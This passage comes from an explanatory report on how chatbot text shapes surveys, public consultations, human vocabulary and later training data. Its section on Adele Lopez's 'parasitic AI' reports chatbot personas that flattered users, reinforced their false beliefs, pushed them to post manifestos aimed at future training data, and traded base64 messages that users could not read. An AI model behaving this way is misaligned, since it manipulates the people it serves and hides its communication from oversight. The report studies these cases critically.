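The evidence for that explanation is weak because it depends on labelling individual comments. The researchers measured predictability with GPT-2, a model from 2019, and labelled comments using a detector that OpenAI released the same year. They classed a comment as model-assisted if the detector rated it among the 30% least human. But only about a quarter of the period they studied came after ChatGPT's release. If they applied the cut-off to the whole sample and comments were spread evenly over time, at least a sixth of the labels must be wrong, even if ChatGPT wrote every later comment.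 The detector gave the average comment only a 28.6% probability of being human, although people almost certainly wrote most of them. The average comment was also only 34 words long, which is very little text for any detector.

La Cava and colleagues, who used a stricter method on long comments, never found more than 1.3% model text in Reddit's main politics forum. If their figure is even roughly right, people wrote most of the comments that Wang and colleagues labelled as model-assisted. The measure of slant also counts phrases, so a person who repeats a post's phrases would appear to move towards its position.

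The overall shifts in slant and toxicity don't depend on the labels, so they are more reliable, but their cause is less certain. Wang and colleagues found no similar shift when they set the start date before ChatGPT's release, including around the 2022 midterm elections. This makes earlier events an unlikely explanation but doesn't rule out later ones, such as Congress's criminal referral of Donald Trump on 19 December. The researchers also acknowledge that a change in what people post does not show that their beliefs changed.

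### Getting better evidence of opinion

Verified panels, whose members prove their identity and build up a record over many surveys, are the best protection against answers that don't come from a person. In the Prolific-funded study, companies that recruit participants directly gave better data than those that pass on participants from other suppliers. The difference was several times larger than the effect of agents or AI help. The direct recruiters also cost less per usable answer, despite charging higher prices. Prolific sells this kind of panel, but *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, a review of the field, also puts supervised and identity-checked studies at lower risk. It warns that nobody has independently tested the platforms' defences against people who try to beat them.

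Westwood agrees that verification is necessary and said in April 2026 that the technology for it already exists, according to Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026). But verification can't show who wrote an answer. Prolific advertises that it checks its participants' identity documents, yet about 9% of its participants in the keystroke studies seemed to submit text they hadn't typed.

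In a recorded interview, the interviewer can check that a respondent is a real person and holds the opinion they gave, for example by asking why they are worried about flooding. Interviews can also reveal that suspected bots are people. When researchers invited suspected bots to video interviews, they found people in other countries who spoke little English and took surveys for money, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*. Interviews are expensive, and Rilla and colleagues point out that recording raises privacy concerns. A pollster could interview a random sample of respondents and compare their spoken and written answers to estimate how far to trust the other responses.

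An official running a consultation can list the distinct arguments and judge each on its merits instead of counting letters. If 900 of 1,000 letters say that a site floods, the official checks the drainage records once. As in the correlation example, the last 800 letters would add little even if they were all sincere. This approach only partly solves the problem, because a chatbot can supply new arguments as easily as it repeats old ones, and the official could end up checking a long list of concerns that no resident has. Officials can also legitimately consider how many people care about an issue, but a random survey of residents measures that better than letters do.

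The easiest step is to ask people whether they used AI. Many will say so if admitting it has no bad consequences, as a third of the Prolific participants did. It is better to ask separately about the wording and the ideas than to accept a yes or no. The question should come at the end, because Rilla and colleagues warn that drawing attention to AI can make participants suspicious. Researchers can then calculate the results with and without the answers that involved AI. If 56% of the full sample support a proposal but only 50% of those who wrote alone do, they should report both figures and check whether people who used AI differ from those who didn't in age, language or anything else that might explain the gap.

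## Where a model's verbal habits come from and how people carry them

Neighbours who have never met can send a council similar letters because their chatbots tend to produce the same words and arguments. A stylistic attractor is a wording, tone or theme that recurs in a model's output across many different prompts. Pretraining gives a model many styles, from tabloid stories to legal notices. Preference training then makes a few of them more probable, and the most likely wording keeps recurring when people use the chatbot.

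A single user rarely notices that a model repeats itself, because someone who asks only once sees a reasonable answer. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a chatbot that answers five separate requests for a coffee joke with the same joke (the coffee filed a police report because it got mugged).

Most of the narrowing seems to happen in the second step, preference training. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study by Liu in which training on example answers preserved variety and preference training reduced it. Afterwards, the model's answers all had the same meaning for 40% to 79% of the questions in a standard test. Some of that agreement is desirable because the test asks factual questions.

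### What raters reward

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, investigated whether preference training explains the overuse of words such as "delve". They cut 9,853 biomedical abstracts from 2020 in half and had two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 continue the first halves. One version had only been pretrained, while the other had also gone through later training, including preference training. "Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the first version's text and 51.4 times in the second's. "Underscore" rose from 4.3 to 124.9. The second version used 814 words significantly more often than the first, and 813 of those words were also more frequent in its text than in the second halves the scientists had written.

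This comparison can't isolate the effect of preference training, because the second version was also trained in following instructions and in safety. Juzek and Ward therefore ran an experiment with 400 people from the Global South, where AI companies often hire raters. 90% of the participants were from Africa and 10% from Southeast Asia. Participants chose between two abstracts of similar content and length, one with many of the favoured words and one with few. After the researchers excluded careless participants, 52.4% of the remaining 4,039 choices were for the abstract with more of the favoured words.

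The evidence for even this small preference is weaker than it looks. The main test treats the choices as independent, although each participant made as many as 20. A second analysis allows for differences between participants and abstracts, but it tests whether the preference differs from zero instead of from 50%. Its standard error implies a 95% range of about 49% to 55%, which includes 50%, or no preference. Participants also chose the word-heavy abstract only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", the word whose use had grown most in Llama. Juzek and Ward suggest the word may have stood out and put people off.

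There is better evidence that raters prefer familiar text in general. Zhang, Yu and colleagues analyzed 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct. The answer that raters found more helpful tended to be the one to which a pretrained model assigned a higher probability. Raters may have had good reasons, since equally correct answers can differ in clarity. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) points out that text sampled to be improbable is often defective.

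*Verbalized Sampling* also derives what such a preference does in training. Among equally good answers:

new probability ∝ (old probability)^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β

Here α is how much the ratings reward familiar text, and β is how strongly training keeps the model close to its pretrained version. Suppose a pretrained model writing letters about new homes calls the extra traffic "significant" 50% of the time, "serious" 30% and "bad" 20%. If α is 0.5 and β is 0.25, γ is 3. Cubing the probabilities and rescaling them to add up to 100% gives 78%, 17% and 5%, so the raters' mild preference for familiar text raises the share of "significant" from 50% to 78%.

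This mechanism explains the repeated joke better than it explains the frequent use of "nuanced". The pretrained Llama hardly ever used that word, and the formula makes rare choices rarer, so something in the later training probably rewarded such words specifically.

Replacing human raters with a model may not help. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* cites research in which model judges favored text they could easily predict, whoever wrote it. Not every model loses variety, however. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that output can also be more varied than the text it is supposed to match, depending on the model and the data.

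### How OpenAI's models came to mention goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is unusually useful because the company could check what its training rewarded, which outsiders can only infer. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, mostly in metaphors. The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI traced it to an optional "Nerdy" personality. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, so the mentions were nearly 80 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in others.

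OpenAI then compared outputs for the same task with and without goblins or gremlins. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the outputs that mentioned them. The habit also spread to responses without the Nerdy setting, where mentions grew by nearly the same proportion during training. OpenAI describes a loop in which training rewards a playful style, some rewarded answers contain the tic, the model produces it more often, and developers use those answers as examples for further training.

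In March 2026 OpenAI retired the personality. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words from training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training and still had the habit. The company added an instruction against the habit to Codex, its programming tool.

The account gives good evidence of a cause because OpenAI could examine the reward as well as the finished text. It also shows that a habit can pass from one model to the next within a company through reused outputs. So if a new model overuses the same phrase as an older one, that alone doesn't prove the new model learned it from people's posts.

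### Similar answers from different models

Different companies' models also share habits. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests from real users, with 50 answers per model to each request. They compared the answers using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Texts with nearly the same meaning have a similarity close to 1. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to a request was above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

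Some of the overlap was word for word. Two Qwen models, asked for a motto for a self-help page, both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies in different countries, used several of the same phrases to describe an iPhone case. Jiang and colleagues suggest shared training data or contamination with other models' output as possible causes, but could not test either.

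Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) objected in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that any two answers to the same request will be fairly similar. They measured how similar two of the original models' answers are when they express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief.

| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| To different requests | 0.11 | 0.05% |
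| To the same request, with different ideas | 0.70 to 0.72 | 20% to 32% |
| To the same request, all pairs | Above 0.8 | 61% |

The fair comparison is between the last two rows. Answers to the same request exceed 0.8 two to three times as often as answers with different ideas do, so there is some convergence, but much less than it appears from the first row. Jiang and colleagues describe the comparison with unrelated answers as only a reference for the scale.

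Jiang and colleagues reported that metaphors about time formed two clusters, rivers and weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues counted the metaphors directly and found that rivers were much more common. In their test of 15 newer models, 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river and 13.6% to a weaver. Among 43 of the original models, the river appeared in 90% of answers and the weaver in 3%. However, time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tested.

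Neither team knows whether people would do any better. People have long compared time to a river, so models may be repeating a human habit. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect answers from crowd workers for comparison, but left them out because they suspected that a language model had written most of them.

Users can get more variety by asking for it. When Schaeffer and colleagues told the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%, though fewer answers were classifiable. In *Verbalized Sampling*, asking for several answers with their probabilities made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse. Most people who want an objection letter probably just ask for one, so neighbours may send similar letters even if they use different chatbots.

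These habits also appear in languages other than English. Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, had GPT-4.1-mini complete sentences from news published before ChatGPT's release, up to 100,000 per language. In English, a form of "emphasize" appeared in 16 of the original human endings and 5,180 of the model's. Verbs with that meaning were among the model's most overused words in 24 of the 34 languages, and nouns for importance or priority were in 20.

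### What happens when two chatbots talk

An attractor can also be a theme that takes over a long conversation. Anthropic described the best-known example in May 2025, in the system card (a report on a model's testing) for Claude Opus 4. When two copies of the model talked to each other with no set task, their conversations drifted towards discussing consciousness, expressing gratitude and using mystical language, and often ended in emojis and silence. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state and said it had not trained the model to behave that way.

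According to the forum post *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state*, roughly all open-ended conversations between two copies of a Claude model end in a state of "spiritual bliss". The system card, as quoted in *Why Are These AI Chatbots Blissing Out?*, reports that about 13% of interactions reached this state within 50 turns in automated tests where the model had a specific task or role, sometimes a harmful one. The two figures are compatible because a task gives the model something else to talk about. Anthropic also saw the pattern in other Claude models and knew of no comparable state.

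The most likely explanation is a feedback loop, since each copy's reply becomes the other's prompt. Suppose the odds that a reply is mystical start at 1 to 99 and grow by a fifth with every turn. The probability is then 71% after 30 turns and 99% after 50, even though nobody would notice the initial tendency in a single answer. In an ordinary chat, a person interrupts the loop by asking about something like drainage, but may strengthen it by enjoying the mystical replies and asking for more.

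The loop explains the drift but not why it leads to mysticism rather than to some other topic. People were sharing such conversations before the system card appeared. Anthropic's Sam Bowman told Asterisk, in *Claude Finds God*, that he and a colleague had seen examples on the internet.

### The personas that Lopez found on Reddit

A few months later, Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025) described people who posted similar material on behalf of their chatbots. Lopez reports reading through "hundreds if not thousands" of possible accounts, mostly on Reddit. Almost nothing fitted the pattern before January 2025, and cases multiplied at the start of April. Lopez traced nearly all of them to ChatGPT, probably to GPT-4o, and considers OpenAI's 27 March update to that model a likelier trigger than the better-known, excessively flattering version of late April.

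In a typical case, a user announced that their chatbot had "awakened" as a persona, a character with its own name that continued from chat to chat. The user wrote a short introduction and pasted in a long manifesto by the persona about consciousness, recursion and spirals. The account's earlier interests then faded, and the chatbot wrote most of its comments. Lopez found several kinds of activity:

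- Users shared "seeds", which are prompts that call up a similar persona in someone else's chatbot. Lopez tried a few on GPT-5, and about half worked.
- They published "spores", longer descriptions that let a particular persona continue in a new chat or on another company's model.
- They copied messages between two chatbots so that the personas could converse. One such conversation switched to base64, a code that most people can't read, so the two users were probably relaying messages without knowing what they said.
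- They posted manifestos, many of them with the stated purpose of getting these ideas into the training data of future models.

Relay can hardly be more literal than this. One user commented, "We are being used as copy and paste bots."

### Whether "parasitic" is the right word

Lopez compares the personas to parasites because, in most of the cases, they seemed to reinforce users' false beliefs while getting users to spread them. Lopez thinks this was probably unintentional, but takes seriously the possibility that the personas act as agents with goals.

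The observations are weak evidence of how common or harmful this was. Lopez picked the accounts by hand because they fit a pattern, so their similarity is partly a result of the search. There is also no count of the users these cases were drawn from, so we can't calculate a rate. Even 2,000 genuine cases would be about 0.001% of the 190 million daily ChatGPT users that Lopez assumes, although that count would miss people who never post on Reddit. Lopez lists heavy drug use, mental illness and an interest in mysticism as the strongest predictors, but without a comparison group we can't tell whether these were more common than among other users of the same forums.

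The commenter nostalgebraist offered altruism as a simpler explanation. Someone who believes a chatbot is conscious and in distress has an ordinary reason to post on its behalf, whereas the hosts of parasites don't volunteer. On this view, describing the posts without the users' beliefs is like describing Christianity as a strange text that gets people to copy it. Lopez replied that a host's willingness doesn't make a parasite harmless, and that the chatbots had also given users an inflated sense of their own importance. Other commenters doubted the second point, because people who already felt overlooked may have been most drawn to such chats.

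User demand also explains a good deal. Lopez acknowledges that users often wanted to bring out this behaviour and then show it off. A chatbot that tends to agree with its user would produce more of it. In *Parasitic AI* (2026), a follow-up written for CivAI, Lopez reports that when one user later confronted ChatGPT, it answered, "We thought that's what you wanted". Lopez points out that this is weak evidence, because the answer may come from the same tendency to please the user.

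It's also possible that some users were role-playing. One commenter thought some of the imagery in similar Claude texts came from internet horror fiction, and a user can keep such a story going without believing it. The posts alone don't show which users believed what they posted.

Altruism, demand and role-play explain why people posted, but not why unconnected people's chatbots produced spirals. Users may have copied the theme from each other's seeds, or the seeds may have carried little information and triggered something already in the models. One commenter compared this second possibility to prions, misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold. It fits the evidence better, because Claude produced spirals in conversation with itself, and another commenter reported that Llama 2 had written about recursion and its own awareness in 2023. Researchers could test it by giving seeds to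 models whose training ended before April 2025 and comparing the results with those from neutral prompts of the same length.

### After OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o

OpenAI retired GPT-4o on 7 August 2025, but users campaigned for its return and got it back within days. An OpenAI employee said that GPT-4o had clearly written many of the messages asking for its return. The company was in the same position as a council that receives a pile of chatbot-written letters, although these senders very probably did want what their messages asked for.

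In the March 2026 follow-up, Lopez reports that about half of the tracked accounts had stopped posting such material since GPT-4o was withdrawn. This is consistent with GPT-4o being the main cause, but people also lose interest over seven months, and Lopez gives no figure for similar accounts devoted to something else. The follow-up also corrects the first post, which called projects such as manifestos and seeds "a very consistent development". Lopez now reports them in about 30% of cases. Both figures come from one person's hand-picked sample.

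### What people choose to post

People decide which of a model's outputs are worth posting on the public web. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, of which 20 are mystical. If users post 30% of the mystical answers and 1% of the others, about 6 mystical and 10 ordinary answers appear online. Mystical answers would then make up 2% of the model's output but about 38% of the posts. For the same reason, Lopez's accounts can't show how often GPT-4o wrote about spirals.

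More ordinary text goes through the same selection. A LinkedIn member may ask for three versions of a post and publish the one that sounds most professional. If members share the raters' taste for familiar text, their choices add to the narrowing that began with preference training. If people also delete well-known model words such as "delve" but keep less familiar ones such as "underscore", posted text could contain fewer of a model's well-known habits and more of the ones that few people notice.

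Other readers then select again by voting and sharing. One commenter on Lopez's post says they argued as early as November 2022 that this process could favour personas that encourage their own spread. This can happen without any persona intending it, because text that asks readers to repost it will get more reposts if some of them do, as with chain letters. Developers who collect these posts as training data get what people liked enough to post, which may differ considerably from what models usually write.

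The size of the difference is unknown because researchers who collect posts never see the answers that users discarded. A chatbot's provider could compare the answers that users copy with the ones they don't, since it has both.

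## Testing whether people now write and speak like models

When a LinkedIn member posts a chatbot's phrase, the phrase spreads, but the member hasn't necessarily adopted it. Uptake means that people use a model's favoured wording when no model is helping them. The usual evidence for uptake is that words such as "delve" have become more common, which could happen in four ways:

- People paste text that a model wrote.
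- People read such text aloud, for example in a lecture or a podcast introduction.
- The word was already spreading before ChatGPT and would have kept spreading anyway.
- People have picked the word up from chatbots, or from other people who did.

Written text is poor evidence that people themselves have changed how they use language, because researchers rarely know whether a model helped write it. Spoken conversation is better evidence because speakers can't paste in a model's words.

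### "Delve" in podcasts

*Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest test on speech. Axios' *AI is changing how we write and speak* describes an earlier version, which used 740,249 hours of recordings. The 2026 version uses 737,083 hours from 824,634 English-language podcast episodes.

To leave out scripted shows, the researchers kept only episodes in which at least two people took turns speaking. They then trained a classifier, which was about 90% accurate, on 399 episodes that listeners had rated for signs of spontaneity, such as fillers, repetitions and corrections. They transcribed every episode with the same software because "um" suddenly became more common in YouTube's own transcripts around May 2020, probably when YouTube changed its transcription model.

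To find the words that ChatGPT favours, they had three early GPT models polish, improve or clarify older scientific abstracts. They gave each word a score:

GPT score = log(odds that an edited abstract contains the word ÷ odds that an original one does)

If a word appears in 1% of the originals and 40% of the edited versions, the odds are 0.0101 and 0.667. Their ratio is 66 and the score is 4.2. "Delve" had the highest score, above 4, and "underscore", "boast" and "meticulous" scored above 2.5. The researchers also removed irrelevant meanings from the podcast counts, so an episode about Taylor Swift would not count as a use of "swift".

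The next problem was to estimate how often podcasters would have said "delve" if ChatGPT had never existed. The researchers used a method called synthetic control, which builds a substitute for "delve" out of other words:

1. For each month, they calculated the share of episodes that contained "delve".
2. They looked for comparison words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids. They excluded the 20 words closest in meaning to "delve", because a speaker who switches to "delve" may say "explore" less often.
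3. From the rest, they took the 100 words whose use had followed the most similar path in the six years before ChatGPT.
4. They chose weights for these words so that the weighted mix tracked "delve" as closely as possible over those six years. The mix for "delve" was 24% "arc", 20% "dose", 16% "convey" and smaller amounts of eight other words.
5. They continued the same mix after ChatGPT's release and compared it with the actual use of "delve".

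If the mix predicts that 5% of episodes will contain "delve" and 7.2% do, the word is 44% above its estimate. To see how often such a gap appears by chance, the researchers repeated the procedure on each of the 100 comparison words. None rose as far above its own estimate as "delve" did in science and technology podcasts. If ChatGPT had no effect, "delve" would have about a 1% chance of ranking first among 101 words.

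The table shows how far "delve" was above or below its estimate, with 95% ranges in brackets.

| Podcasts | 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release | November 2025 to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% (+22 to +63) | −15% (−35 to +8) |
| Education | +32% (−5 to +75) | −11% (−40 to +31) |
| Business | +31% (0 to +67) | −30% (−50 to +3) |
| Mixed sample of all topics | +9% (−15 to +32) | −35% (−57 to −7) |
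| Sports | −7% (−40 to +41) | −38% (−68 to +13) |

The rise is clear only for science and technology and is borderline for business. In the mixed sample, the evidence for the later fall is stronger than the evidence for the earlier rise.

The evidence is stronger when it includes other words. Of the 36 words with the highest GPT scores, 28 grew faster after the release than estimated, 13 of them clearly. The other eight grew more slowly, two of them clearly. On average, use of the 36 words rose about 7% a year relative to their estimates. The researchers also ran the test as if ChatGPT had come out in each of 28 earlier months, and found no average speed-up. An older trend is therefore unlikely to explain the growth, because it would have to affect ChatGPT's words in particular and accelerate around the time of its release.

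Scripts are harder to rule out. The classifier used the middle of each episode, but the word counts appear to cover whole episodes, which last 54 minutes on average. A host who reads an AI-written introduction with the phrase "delve into" and then talks freely for an hour would add one episode to the count. Removing the ten channels that used "delve" most didn't change the result, so a few hosts can't explain it. Hundreds of hosts with AI-written introductions could. Counting only words from the middle of each episode would be a simple way to check.

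The later fall in "delve" has two possible explanations. Yakura and colleagues suggest that speakers dropped the word once it became known as a sign of AI. But podcasters could also have been reading scripts written by ChatGPT, which came to use the word less. When the researchers had models revise arXiv abstracts, GPT-3.5 Turbo multiplied the odds of "delve" by about 380 and GPT-4o by 40, while GPT-5 reduced them, multiplying them by 0.7. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" have stayed above their estimates, although GPT-5 no longer overuses most of the typical words. That slightly favours the view that people adopted the words themselves, unless the scripts now come from other companies' models.

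### Picking up a chatbot's words in an experiment

In April 2026 the same researchers tested directly whether people pick up a chatbot's words. They had 496 people play a game in which the player had to work out which of six pictures a chatbot was describing. The researchers had secretly told the chatbot to use one word from each of nine pairs of synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup" and "repair" or "fix", with the word chosen at random for each player. After each of 12 rounds, the player described the picture aloud.

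Players then did three minutes of arithmetic and pattern puzzles. Afterwards, with no chatbot present, they described new pictures for an imagined future player.

| | Used the word if the chatbot had used it | Used the word if the chatbot had used its synonym |
|---|---|---|
| During the game | 61% | 17% |
| After the puzzles, with new pictures | 58% | 23% |

When the players finally had to choose between the two words, they picked the chatbot's word 63% of the time. Only 15 of the 496 players had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary.

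Because the words were assigned at random, neither older trends nor scripts can explain the difference. The experiment is therefore the best evidence that a chatbot's word choices can carry over into speech. However, the delay was only three minutes, and the players were still doing much the same task. They also already knew both words in each pair, so saying "mug" instead of "cup" took no effort. A word like "delve" is more formal, and someone who has just read it may still find it too stiff to say. People also copy each other's words in conversation, to a similar extent according to Yakura and colleagues, so the effect is not specific to AI.

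### Comparing the words with their synonyms

In *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025) used a smaller and more carefully chosen set of podcasts. They collected 22.1 million words from 1,326 episodes of 17 conversational shows, mostly about science and technology, and listened to a sample episode of each show to check that it was unscripted. They took equal numbers of episodes from before and after 2022 for each show.

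They tracked words that earlier research had linked to AI, 20 of which appeared in the podcasts. For comparison, they tracked 87 synonyms, such as "explore" and "investigate" for "delve". Use of the AI-linked words rose by about 23% on a weighted average, while use of the synonyms rose by about 3%, which could easily be chance. If podcasters had just begun to talk more about research, use of both groups should have risen.

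The results for individual words are much more mixed. Fourteen of the 20 rose and six fell. "Surpass" and "boast" more than doubled. "Delve" rose by 47%, but only from about 30 uses to 50, too few for the increase to be statistically significant. "Realm" and "crucial" fell significantly, although both are well-known AI words. The other podcast study, by Yakura and colleagues, instead found that "crucial" rose faster after ChatGPT's release.

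Changes in subject matter may explain some of the increase. Use of "align" rose by 37%, and Anderson and colleagues point out that people now talk more about aligning AI with human values. Despite the equal number of episodes, Lex Fridman's podcast, which often covers AI, also supplied about 21% of the words before 2022 and 31% afterwards, because its episodes got longer.

Anderson and colleagues draw no conclusion about the cause. Many of the words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT and may have reached a phase of rapid growth on their own, as "touch base" and "awesome" did in the 2000s. Models could also have learned to favour these rising words and then sped up their spread. The researchers do not try to estimate how usage would have changed without ChatGPT, which is what a synthetic control does.

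### News in 34 languages

A change that appeared in many languages at once would be harder to put down to a local fashion. Juzek looked for one in news text. The sentence-completion test that revealed the overuse of "emphasize" also supplied a ranked list of AI words for each language. Counting a word at most once per ending, and only in the first 12 words or punctuation marks, gives its score:

log prevalence ratio = log((endings by the model with the word + ½) ÷ (original endings with the word + ½))

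For "emphasize", the ratio is 5,180.5/16.5, or 314, and its logarithm is 5.75. Adding ½ to each count keeps the ratio finite for words like "additionally", which appeared in 421 of the model's endings and none of the originals.

Juzek then took the 20 nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with the highest ratios in each language and measured how common they were in real news. Between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, their frequency rose by 15.1% on average across the languages. The frequency of 20 baseline words, which the model used about as often as people did, fell by 4.5%.

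The change varied widely between languages. The AI words rose by 89% in Romanian, 71% in German and 26% in English, but fell in eight languages, including by 33% in Persian and 30% in Japanese. All 34 changes, including the falls, were statistically significant, but significance means little with samples this large. The collection consists of shuffled sentences with no record of their source, so any of these figures could partly reflect a change in which news sites it covers. Using the top 50 words instead of the top 20 reduces the average rise to 9.9%.

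Even a perfectly consistent rise in a word's use would not show that journalists had adopted it, because they can use chatbots to write. If a model uses a word 314 times as often as people do, the word becomes 25% more common when models write just 0.08% of the text. The multiple is probably much lower in real news articles than in this test, but even at ten times the human rate, models writing less than 3% of the text would produce the same increase. By the summer of 2025, about 9% of American newspaper articles showed detectable AI use. Direct chatbot use could therefore account for the whole increase in English, even if no journalist had picked up words from models.

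### Words that people avoid

Publicity probably reversed the growth of "delve" and "intricate", which became less common in arXiv abstracts from April 2024 while "significant" and "additionally" kept rising. Some researchers attributed the fall to the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. *Human-LLM Coevolution* argues that a new model would have affected abstracts later, and that the words had acquired a bad reputation. In the abstract-editing test by Yakura and colleagues, GPT-4o still favoured "delve" heavily, which supports this argument.

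Users can also ask a model to avoid certain words. When instructed not to use "realm", "pivotal", "intricate" and "showcasing", GPT-4o-mini used these words less often in its revisions, but they did not disappear. A decline in such words may therefore mean that people have changed their prompts rather than their own vocabulary.

People avoid only some of the features associated with AI writing. *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (2026) tracked 80 words linked to AI in papers from the publisher MDPI, and most became more common between 2021 and 2025. The share of papers containing "underscores" rose from 0.8% to 22.8%. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), people edited a model's drafts to match their own style. They removed 23% of the 254 em dashes but seldom removed less notorious AI words, perhaps because those words didn't feel foreign to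 them.

Some writers have changed their habits even when they aren't working from a model's draft. Alex Mahadevan, who teaches about AI at the Poynter Institute, a journalism school, told Axios that he now avoids em dashes because readers might think AI wrote his text. Such people are still a minority, at least among medical researchers. *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026) found that em dash use in the discussion sections of clinical preprints roughly tripled after chatbots arrived, and that 23.5% of preprints had one there by the third quarter of 2025.

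Mahadevan's habit is an effect of AI on writing, but it would lower a count of AI-linked features. A falling count is therefore poor evidence that models don't influence people.

### Whether writing is becoming more alike

People could pick up a few words from chatbots without their writing becoming more uniform. In *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026) tested whether writing had become more uniform in 14,262 papers published since 1982 at CHI, the largest conference on human-computer interaction. Vocabulary became more varied in recent years, and sentence rhythm did not become more regular. Papers shared more phrases from 2021, before ChatGPT was released, but this measure had returned to its historical level by 2026. Words typical of AI writing were most common around 2024 and then declined. The prose also became denser and harder to read. That change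 also started too early for chatbots to have caused it, but Kosch and colleagues think chatbots accelerated it.

Researchers at the University of Southern California reached the opposite conclusion. According to Axios, they found that writing style became much less varied in scientific journals, local news and social media after ChatGPT's release. Both results could be right, since CHI is one conference with demanding reviewers, while the other study covered several kinds of text. Neither study can be used to tell whether people changed how they write or let a model write for them.

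Experiments can test whether using a model changes how people write, because the researcher controls who gets help. Liapis and Panagopoulos (2026) summarise several in *Technohybridism*. In one, by Agarwal and colleagues (2025), AI writing suggestions moved Indian participants' writing towards Western styles. In others, essays or stories written with a model's help were more alike than those people wrote alone. *The Assistant Erased You* (2026) reports that a computer was much less able to identify who wrote personal messages after an AI assistant had rewritten them.

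These experiments are good evidence that help from a model makes texts more alike. They don't show that people write like models on their own, because the model was still helping. An Indian writer who accepts a Western-sounding suggestion may write as before once the suggestions stop.

### After the tool is gone

In an experiment described by Fortune (2025), researchers at Swinburne University of Technology had people write Facebook Marketplace listings before and after seeing listings written by ChatGPT. The average length rose from 33 characters to 87. But any longer example might have had the same effect by showing people how much detail to include. To isolate ChatGPT's influence, the researchers would need to show another group human-written listings of the same length.

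In *When ChatGPT is gone*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) followed people for longer. They gave 61 students creative tasks, such as listing unusual uses for an everyday object, on seven consecutive days. Half of the students could use ChatGPT from the second day to the sixth. Everyone worked without it on the first and last days, and again a month later, when they had to think of uses for a sponge.

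The students with ChatGPT had more original and more useful ideas only while they had access to it, but their ideas stayed more similar to one another after they lost it. On a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, the similarity scores were almost equal at the start, at 0.35 for the ChatGPT group and 0.36 for the others. A month after the experiment, the ChatGPT group scored 0.39 and the others 0.33.

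That is the longest-lasting effect in any of these experiments, but it rests on one task and about 30 students in each group. It also concerns ideas, not wording. Students who had seen ChatGPT's lists may have remembered a way of coming up with uses and still described those uses entirely in their own words.

### A study that could settle it

Anderson and colleagues describe the evidence needed for a stronger causal claim. Researchers would have to follow the same speakers over time, recording how much AI-written language each encountered, how they used AI tools, and how their word choices changed. The speech would have to be unassisted, for example from a monthly in-person conversation on a topic the speaker learns only on arrival.

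Comparing heavy chatbot users with people who never use one would not be enough to measure how chatbots affect language. The two groups probably differ in age, work and education, and the non-users still hear AI-favoured words from other people. In a simulation by Yakura and colleagues, a single source that many people listened to also changed the word choices of people who had no contact with it. If this also happens in reality, the comparison would underestimate the effect of chatbots.

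Random assignment would solve most of these problems. Researchers could give several hundred volunteers the same chatbot for everyday use, and secretly set each person's copy to use a randomly chosen word from each of many pairs more often, as in the picture game. Suppose "repair" starts at 30% of all uses of "repair" and "fix" in both groups. After six months, it is at 38% among people whose chatbot used "repair" more often and 32% among those whose chatbot used "fix" more often. The 6-point difference would be due to the chatbots' word choices, because any older trend, change of topic or news story about AI words would have affected both groups alike.

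The researchers should then take the chatbot away and keep recording, since a habit that disappears within a week would hardly change the language. They should also test some formal words, because people may readily copy "repair" but never say "delve". Volunteers would have to agree in advance to a study that alters a chatbot's wording, without being told which words it alters. A chatbot company could run the study most easily because it already controls the wording and knows how much each person uses the product, but it would still have to record people talking without the chatbot.

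## What model text in the training data does to later models

A chatbot's phrase in a public post is the same training data for later models whether the person picked it up from the chatbot or pasted it. The best-known worry about such data is model collapse, the loss of variety and accuracy over generations of models. Collapse can happen in models much simpler than language models, and the cause is easiest to see with a bell curve.

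### Why repeated copying loses variety

Suppose the lengths of objection letters follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ² (the average squared distance from the mean, which measures spread). Someone who has only a sample of the letters does the following:

1. Compute the mean and variance of the n lengths in the sample.
2. Draw a new bell curve with that mean and variance.
3. Pick n new lengths at random from the new curve, throw the old ones away and start again.

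The fitted variance is slightly too small on average. It measures distances from the sample's own mean, m, which always sits in the middle of the sample, while the true mean may lie to one side. For any sample:

average of (x − μ)² = average of (x − m)² + (m − μ)²

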